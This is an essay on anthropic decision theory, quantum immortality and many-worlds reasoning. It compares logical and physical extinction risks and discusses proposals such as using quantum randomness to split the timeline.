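In his 2017 paper, Armstrong avoids choosing between the two assumptions. He argues that probability is the wrong tool for these problems, partly because people with different assumptions can calculate different probabilities and still make the same decisions. Anthropic decision theory starts from what a person values and how her decision is connected with those of her copies, and uses only ordinary probabilities, such as 1/2 for a fair coin.

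Suppose each time Sleeping Beauty wakes, she can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. She knows she will make the same choice at every awakening. If she cares about the total gain of all her copies, a price of £x gives an expected gain of ½ × 2(1 − x) − ½x = 1 − 3x/2, so she buys at anything below 67p. If she cares about their average gain, the expected gain is ½(1 − x) − ½x = ½ − x, so she pays at most 50p. She bets as if she accepted self-indication in the first case and self-sampling in the second. A selfish Beauty could do either, depending on whether she identifies with one body or with whoever has her psychology.

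Armstrong introduces self-confirming linkings for people who are not exact copies. These are beliefs about how two people's decisions are related, and they come true if both hold them. An agent who follows the theory accepts such a linking with anyone who will do the same, then maximises expected utility.

The method also works for the bombs. Suppose every survivor can buy, for £x, a coupon that pays £1 if the trigger was quantum. A survivor who adds up gains by measure expects a gain of 1/2 × 1/10 × (1 − x) from the quantum case and a loss of x/20 from the logical one, so she pays up to 50p. One who averages over survivors expects a gain of (1 − x)/2 and a loss of x/20, so she pays up to 10/11 of a pound, or about 91p. If she averages over everyone who was alive before the explosion, her limit is 50p again. These limits equal the two probabilities a survivor might assign to a quantum trigger,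 and the group of people she cares about plays the role of the reference class.

Armstrong applies the theory to the doomsday argument, according to which our early place in human history means that extinction is probably near. He compares two coupons, one that pays if humanity survives and one that pays on an unrelated event of the same probability. An average utilitarian prefers the second because £1 raises the average more when fewer people share it, though her choice makes her look as if she fears extinction. A total utilitarian has no such preference.

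None of this determines how much a person should care about measure. Adding up gains gives 50p only if the survivor already values a tenth of the measure at a tenth of the whole, and the €5 offer put that assumption in doubt.

Armstrong (2018), in *Duplication versus probability*, comes closer to that doubt. A soldier carrying an urgent message has fallen into a deep hole and finds a lever that would create a duplicate of him at the top. He could instead break the lever and use its wiring as a rope, which would give him a 50% chance of getting out. If the message matters most to him, he should pull the lever, because the duplicate is certain to deliver it. Being certain to end up both inside and outside the hole is therefore different from having a 50% chance of being in either place. In the comments, Armstrong added that if duplication were a kind of probability, this choice would violate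 the independence axiom.

Armstrong had come to doubt many worlds, rather than concluding that its believers should stop treating measure as probability. Branching looked to him like a mass of duplications, and he saw no reason why anyone's experience should follow the branches of larger measure. Yet chairs are stable and people do not tunnel through walls, which is what one would expect if measure were a probability. This moved him towards other interpretations, such as the transactional one.

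A commenter replied that duplication can imitate chance very well. If someone repeatedly splits you into equal copies, and each copy sees a different result, almost all your copies will eventually have records that look random. That explains fair coins, but explaining biased ones requires weighting the copies by measure, and Armstrong could not find a reason to do so.

### A digit of pi and seven coins

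Miller and Turchin, in *Quantum Immortality*, combine a logical and a quantum trigger in one experiment. Before going to sleep, you guess the tenth digit of pi, which you do not know. During the night, quantum events determine how seven coins land. Somebody kills you in your sleep unless your guess was right or all seven coins land heads.

Your guess is right with probability 1/10. If it is wrong, you survive only if all seven coins land heads, which has probability 1/128. This adds 0.9/128, or about 0.007, to your chance of survival, for a total of about 10.7%. A survivor should therefore be about 93% confident (0.1/0.107) of having guessed correctly. Either a correct guess or seven heads is enough to survive, so one commenter was wrong to multiply 1/10 by 1/128, which gives 0.00078, the chance of both.

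If you believe in quantum immortality and are certain you will wake up, you also know that you will then be 93% confident in your guess. It seems that you should already be 93% confident tonight, though you have learned nothing about pi. Miller and Turchin see three ways out: you can give up estimating probabilities, accept that you can predict the digit, or posit a "future anthropic shadow", in which events that will help you survive later are more likely to happen to you now. They think the third deserves serious consideration because the other two are so unsatisfactory.

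The paradox seems to come from mixing the two ways of counting survivors. If survivors are weighted by measure, the probability of a correct guess rises from 10% to 93% overnight, which is an ordinary update on the surprising news of being alive. If only the existence of a survivor matters, waking up is no surprise, because the coins save someone in a small part of the measure even when the guess is wrong. The probability then stays at 10%. A person mixes the two methods when she takes her 93% from the first and her certainty of waking from the second.

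Turchin discusses a similar objection, which makes identity depend on the path a person has followed. On this view, if your guess is wrong, you will follow the path on which the coins save you, so you should expect a 90% chance that they will. He sees a drawback, which is that your chances would depend on a history that nobody could work out from your present state. One commenter saw nothing odd in that. If a coin toss decides whether you draw from a bag with one red ball or a bag with a thousand blue ones, you expect red half the time, however many blue balls there are.

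Outside observers have a reason to prefer 93%. If many people take the test and somebody checks the survivors' guesses, about 93% will be right in nearly all of the measure. A survivor who bets at 10% would lose money to anyone who had seen those results.

Turchin and Miller (2025) apply the puzzle to people who expect AI to destroy humanity. Such a person might survive because she was wrong about the danger, which resembles the digit, or because humanity was extremely lucky, which resembles the coins. The answer could affect how she invests and what she says in public, since she can be rewarded only in a world with survivors. They discuss one possible shadow, a war over Taiwan that would cut the supply of computer chips and slow AI down. A sceptical commenter pointed out that someone who has never received a fedora could just as well suppose that she only experiences branches without one.

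### The price of rejecting quantum immortality

Mark William O'Brien's *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality*, accepted for publication in *Synthese*, separates the question of whether surviving a quantum suicide experiment is evidence for many worlds from the question of whether a person should expect to survive the next one.

The philosopher David Papineau answers no to the first question, because many worlds guarantees that someone survives but not that it will be me. O'Brien compares this to the objection that a multiverse cannot explain why the constants of physics permit life, because other universes make it more likely that some universe is habitable but not that this one is. Rejecting one explanation appears to mean rejecting the other, yet Papineau, Carroll and Wallace have all shown sympathy for the multiverse explanation. O'Brien adds that "I am the survivor" is informative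 only if something beyond psychological continuity makes a person who she is. Otherwise, she could not have turned out to be anyone else. Carroll explicitly rejects any such essence.

The second question again involves rescaling. In *Why you don't want to get in the box with Schrödinger's cat*, Papineau discusses Peter Lewis's example of a person who can spend an hour in a box that has a 50% chance of filling with poison. He accuses Lewis of "premature renormalisation", because the survivor can set the measure of her own branch to 1 after the hour, but beforehand her chance of living is only a half. O'Brien replies that many worlds contains no objective chances, only branches with different measures. "What will happen?" and "What will I experience, given that I experience something?" are different questions, and the second properly leaves out the branches in which she is dead. In O'Brien's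 view, Wallace's theorem cannot be used to decide between them, because someone must first say whether death belongs among the outcomes to be valued.

To break the tie, O'Brien tells a story about an unstable vacuum. Humanity comes to depend on a new kind of fusion reactor, and then physicists discover that the reactors should have destroyed the world within minutes, though they have been running for over twenty years. People are terrified at first, but as years pass and nothing happens, most come to expect to keep surviving. O'Brien takes this as a reason to prefer the attitude people could live with.

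The story is persuasive about psychology, but it follows only the survivors. In almost all of the measure, everyone died, and the people who had wanted to shut the reactors down were right. O'Brien responds to the objection that the survivors are freak observers by arguing that if no fact settles what one should expect, they are not mistaken about anything. That argument may defend their expectations, but it does not justify running the reactors, because O'Brien limits the case for quantum immortality to value that comes from personal experience.

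## From 2018: dangers shared by every branch and dangers that strike only some

Under linear value, Armstrong's two triggers are equally good only if survivors in one branch can't help anyone in another. The LessWrong post *Ontological uncertainty and diversifying our quantum portfolio* (2018) drops that assumption. It describes ten identical universes, in each of which you are tied to a track with a trolley approaching. Button A has a 10% chance of stopping the trolley in all ten universes and a 90% chance of stopping it in none. Button B uses a quantum random number generator and is certain to stop the trolley in exactly one universe. Each button saves one life on average.

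Suppose, though, that you are a surgeon who can revive trolley victims, and that machines for travelling between universes are possible with probability p. If they are, the one survivor after button B can visit the other nine universes and save everybody, so button B saves (1 − p) × 1 + p × 10 = 1 + 9p lives on average. Button A still saves an average of one, because either everyone survives or no one is left to rescue the others. The post applies the same reasoning to extinction, with repopulation in place of surgery. A commenter asked whether ordinary randomness would work as well, but it would not, because nobody can travel to an outcome that never happened.

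On these terms, even a person with linear value might pay Armstrong's €5. A quantum trigger that spares a share q is worth (1 − p)q + p to her, so if p were 10% or more, she would accept any positive share. But p is surely tiny. Decoherence stops branches from affecting each other, and the post relies on Deutsch's speculative idea that a time traveller would arrive in a parallel universe. One commenter pointed out that if travel were easy, self-copying machines formed by chance in some universe should have reached ours by now. If p is one in a million, button B's advantage is nine millionths of a life.

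### Omega's offer

Dai (2019), in *Six AI Risk/Strategy Ideas*, posed the choice without any travel. Omega appears in every branch that contains some version of you and makes the same offer in each:

- **A:** Omega will destroy the universe if pi and e have the same trillionth digit.
- **B:** Omega will destroy the universe if a quantum random number generator returns 0 when it generates a digit.

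Each option carries a 10% risk. Dai prefers B because it cannot wipe out every branch, and he refers readers to his 2009 example of the 100 simulations, which illustrates the intuition. He then asks how much more risk we should accept under B before the two options are equally good, but does not answer.

The break-even method from Armstrong's puzzle compares option A, worth 0.9 on any value function, with option B, worth V(1 − r) at risk r. Under linear value, B may carry no more risk than A. With V = √q, the options are equal when 1 − r = 0.81, so B's total risk may be as high as 19%. Under the puzzle's logarithmic formula, it may be about 50%, and somebody who counts any survival as full survival should accept any risk below 100%. Doubts about many worlds lower these figures. A person with V = √q who gives many worlds a 50% chance breaks even at about 13%.

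The square root makes less difference here than it did with the bomb, where it allowed the surviving share to fall from a tenth to a hundredth. A concave curve is steepest near zero, so the square root matters most when few branches would survive.

Dai's example is flawed because its digits are already known. According to Numberworld's *Pi* (2021), a page of computing records, Shigeru Kondo calculated a trillion digits of pi in May 2010, the last of which is a 2, and a trillion digits of e two months later. Anyone with access to Kondo's results could therefore find out whether option A is perfectly safe or certain doom. Someone who could check before answering would choose A when it was safe and B otherwise, which with V = √q is worth 0.9 + 0.1 × √0.9, or about 0.995. Armstrong's 10^100th digit avoids this problem, but the problem matters for real dangers because research can sometimes reveal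 a fixed fact in advance, whereas it cannot reveal which result of a quantum event you will see.

### Sorting real dangers

Dai calls a danger that is highly correlated between branches a logical risk, and gives three realistic examples. AI safety might require solving metaphilosophy (the problem of what philosophy is and how to do it well), it might require very difficult global coordination, or dangerous synthetic biology might be easy. His physical risks are global nuclear war, a natural pandemic, an asteroid strike, and a world in which AI safety does not need very difficult coordination but people fail to coordinate anyway for idiosyncratic reasons.

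The distinction could affect priorities. Suppose humanity faces a 10% logical risk and an independent 10% physical risk. Under linear value, cutting either by one percentage point does equal good. With V = √q, the expected value is (1 − L) × √(1 − P), where L is the logical risk and P the physical one, and a small cut in L is worth twice as much as the same cut in P. One commenter on Dai's post agreed that reducing logical risk should come first. But the physical risk would still be the better target if reducing it by the same amount took a third of the resources.

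Coordination on AI appears in both of Dai's lists, and most real dangers probably also have a shared part and a local part. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI safety needs very difficult coordination, and that humanity survives in 10% of the measure if it does and 90% if it doesn't. Anyone in a single branch then has a 50% chance of living. With V = √q, this mixture is worth about 0.63, compared with 0.50 for a purely logical risk of the same size and 0.71 for a purely physical one. Synthetic biology also has both parts, because how easy it is to make a dangerous pathogen depends on chemistry, which is the same in every branch, but whether somebody makes one depends on what people do.

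Asteroid strikes are hard to classify. A commenter thought that they are probably very highly correlated between branches, since an asteroid keeps to its orbit whatever people decide on Earth. The reply was that the branches containing some version of you fall into bundles according to where their asteroids are, so a big strike would kill every version of you in one bundle but leave most of your versions alive.

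Who is right depends on how quickly quantum uncertainty spreads through an orbit. Givental (2026), in *Indeterminism and classical mechanics*, supposes that an error of 1,000 km in an asteroid's position grows to roughly the distance between the Earth and the Sun in ten years. Errors in a chaotic orbit grow exponentially, so an uncertainty of 10^−35 metres, below which he regards length as physically meaningless, would reach that distance in about 92 years. The same calculation gives 56 years if the uncertainty starts at 10^−17 metres, his estimate of the quantum uncertainty in position. Givental chose the growth rate for illustration, and an orbit whose errors grew a tenth as fast would take about 560 years. For the planets, Page (2010), in *Huge Quantum Gravity Effects in the Solar System*, calculates that quantum uncertainty in their relative positions becomes huge only after about 900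 million years.

An asteroid that will hit the Earth in five years will therefore hit it in nearly all the branches that split off from now on, but perhaps not in those that split off centuries ago. It resembles an unknown digit of pi to somebody who counts only future branches, because the outcome is already settled and is the same in nearly all of them. Counting the older branches as well makes it a physical risk that threatens only part of the measure, whereas a digit of pi is the same in every branch, however long ago the branch split off.

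Even a bet on a digit of pi can involve quantum randomness. Albrecht and Phillips (2012), in *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse*, argue that every successful practical use of probability originates in quantum fluctuations. They model colliding objects and estimate how many collisions it takes before quantum uncertainty decides which object takes part in the next one. It takes about 25 for bumper cars, eight for billiard balls and less than one for molecules of air or water. Carroll had proposed bets on the millionth digit of pi as a counterexample. Albrecht and Phillips reply that the digits are fixed, so the randomness in such a bet comes from how people choose which digit to bet on, and noise in their nerves affects that choice.

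If they are right, a bomb-builder who chose the digit's position on a whim might choose differently in different branches, and the bomb would go off in only some of them. A round number like 10^100 is less likely to vary between branches.

Albrecht and Phillips's account of a coin toss is less convincing. They estimate that random nerve delays of about a millisecond change the coin's rotation by half a turn, which makes the result a quantum event. But the speeds and coin size they assume imply over 600 turns a second. At a more realistic 40, the same delays change the rotation by only about a thirtieth of a turn. They offer the calculation as a plausibility argument and admit that it leaves out significant factors, so everyday chance may depend less on quantum events than they suggest.

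### Doors between worlds

A commenter challenged Dai's preference with a case about two koalas in separate rooms. In the first option, both die with probability 1/2. In the second, one of them, chosen at random, dies for certain. The commenter asked why the second option is better. To rule out self-interest, the commenter then imagined a logical and a physical risk to humanity, each with a probability of 1/2, that would strike in 100 years, after the person choosing had died.

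The reply expressed doubt that the welfare of one's copies could ever be irrelevant, and suggested two ways survivors might gain from the loss of other branches. First, if we live in simulations and eventually escape into a larger universe, we may meet copies of ourselves from other branches and have to divide that universe with them. With fewer surviving branches, each gets a larger share. Second, a surviving branch might get better terms in acausal trade, in which agents who cannot communicate cooperate by predicting one another, because whatever it has to offer would be scarcer.

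The koala commenter noticed that such arguments rely on "doors" between worlds. If a door connects two rooms of animals, the survivors in one room can repopulate the other, so emptying one room for certain is better than a 50% chance of emptying both. The 2018 surgeon's machine is such a door. But the commenter saw no clear reason why a door to another branch should be more likely than a door to a logically impossible world, such as one in which the digit of pi is different. Both are beyond current technology, and a sufficiently advanced civilisation might open either kind of door by simulating the world behind it.

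Another participant gave an argument that doesn't rely on the doors. Suppose there are M branches, each with N happy people if it survives, and U(x) is the value of x happy people across all of them. A physical risk of 1/2 leaves half the branches alive, which gives a value of U(MN/2). A logical risk of 1/2 gives an expected value of ½U(0) + ½U(MN). If each extra happy person adds less value than the one before, the physical risk leaves more value. The participant cared more about there being at least some humans than about there being more of them, and thought that in an infinite universe one should use a measure over happy people instead of a count.

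This is concave value applied to people, and it answers the koala question for anyone who feels the same way about koalas, though it does not show that anyone should. The participant also mentioned the logarithm as a standard way to represent diminishing returns, but a plain logarithm is too extreme here. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a person who used it would accept any physical risk short of total extinction to avoid a one-in-a-billion logical risk. Adding a constant inside the logarithm, as in the formula used for Armstrong's puzzle, avoids this.

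The debate about doors then turned to impossible worlds. One participant asked how anyone could simulate a world in which AI safety doesn't require solving metaphilosophy if in fact it does. A world with a different trillionth digit of pi might be easier to simulate, but there would be fewer reasons to simulate it than to simulate a possible world. The koala commenter answered that AI systems will have to think about impossible worlds anyway. An AI deciding whether to research a theory, for example, has to consider what would happen if the theory turned out to be useless.

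But thinking about a false digit does not create people who live with it. A programmer could make every computer in a simulated world report a 7 where pi has a 2, but that would be a possible world with faulty computers. Its inhabitants could survive a bomb that depended on the reported digit, and they might even escape. They would survive because of the programmer's interference, not because their mathematics was different. This favours Dai's side of the exchange, since doors to other branches at least lead to places that exist if many worlds is true.

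### Splitting the timeline

Anyone who prefers physical risks to logical ones might try to convert logical risks into physical ones. Nuño Sempere proposed this in *Splitting the timeline as an extinction risk intervention*, published on 6 February 2022 on his blog and on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. He wanted people to use quantum random number generators to make decisions large enough that different branches would face different dangers. Choosing the colour of your house this way would achieve nothing, because every branch would still face the same dangers.

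In his example, the risk of extinction is 50%. If two branches share the risk completely, the chance that at least one survives is also 50%. If the risks are independent, the chance that both perish is 25%, so the chance that at least one survives rises to 75%. The risk to a person inside either branch is still 50%, so independence has no benefit if value is linear. With V = √q and two branches of equal measure, expected value rises from 0.50 to 0.25 × 1 + 0.5 × √0.5, or about 0.60. Further splitting can raise it to at most √0.5, about 0.71, so the first split provides half of the possible gain.

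A commenter described a version based on a mathematical fact, in which a quantum coin decides which of two fixed million-digit binary numbers matters. Humanity dies in the heads branch if the first number is the product of exactly two primes, and in the tails branch if the second one is. Nobody knows whether either number has this property, but humanity dies in both branches only if both numbers do. But if AI safety requires solving metaphilosophy whichever policy people choose, using a coin to choose between policies cannot protect anyone from the danger of failing to solve it.

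Sempere suggested that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy could use a quantum coin to decide whether to invest in OpenAI, and large donor lotteries could use one too. He also considered adding randomness indiscriminately, for instance by giving cryptocurrency contracts access to quantum random numbers, which he thought might need less than $10 million in seed money. He reported that the summer programme ESPR had used quantum randomness to admit some of its students in about 2019.

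He later added a note that he was "no longer as excited", and quoted two objections. The first was that there are so many branches that some will almost certainly survive anyway. This objection is serious for anyone who cares only that somebody survives. As with the computer errors in Armstrong's puzzle, it is less serious for a person with V = √q, who cares how much of the measure survives.

The commenter who raised the first objection also gave an example in which splitting has a large effect on measure. You think investing in AI is equally likely to be a disaster or a rescue. The right choice removes the risk of catastrophe, and the wrong one makes the risk 98%. Suppose that all the branches following a given choice share the same fate. If you decide with an ordinary coin that lands the same way everywhere, the chance that at least 40% of the measure survives is 51%. A quantum coin raises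 that chance to 100%, because half of the measure gets the right choice. Expected value with V = √q rises from 0.51 to about 0.71.

The second objection Sempere quoted was that the timeline already splits naturally. When the body makes eggs and sperm, single molecules help determine how the parents' DNA recombines, and quantum noise probably affects those molecules. Different branches should therefore soon contain different people, and their societies should diverge within a few hundred years at most. Sempere replied in the comments that some dangers, such as unaligned AI, may arise in most histories even if the details differ. Similarly, a buggy program returns the same wrong answer in almost every branch, even though the electrons in the computer behave differently in each. Natural divergence may also come too late if the danger is only ten years away. The objection still weakens the proposal,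 because large decisions depend on who is in charge and what mood they are in, and quantum noise has been varying both throughout history.

Randomising can also mean choosing a worse option on purpose, as Sempere acknowledged. Suppose one policy gives a 60% chance of survival and another, independently, gives 40%. With V = √q, following the better policy everywhere has an expected value of 0.60. A fair quantum coin raises this only to about 0.61, while lowering the average person's chance of survival from 60% to 50%. A biased quantum coin that assigns 84% of the measure to the better policy raises expected value to about 0.63 and lowers the average chance of survival only to about 57%. The people in the remaining 16% would have to follow a policy they know is worse for them, and they have a reason to do so only if they still care about the other branches.

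Finally, splitting makes it more likely that some branch will be destroyed. In Sempere's example, that chance also rises from 50% to 75%. A commenter argued that if humanity surviving somewhere is good in itself, humanity dying out somewhere should be bad in itself. This symmetry need not hold if value is concave. With V = √q, losing the first half of the measure lowers value by 0.29 and losing the second half lowers it by 0.71, so it is worth risking the first to protect the second. The symmetry is harder to reject for people whose main concern is extreme suffering. The 2018 post conceded that more varied universes could include a new worst one, and that a new best one might not make up for it.
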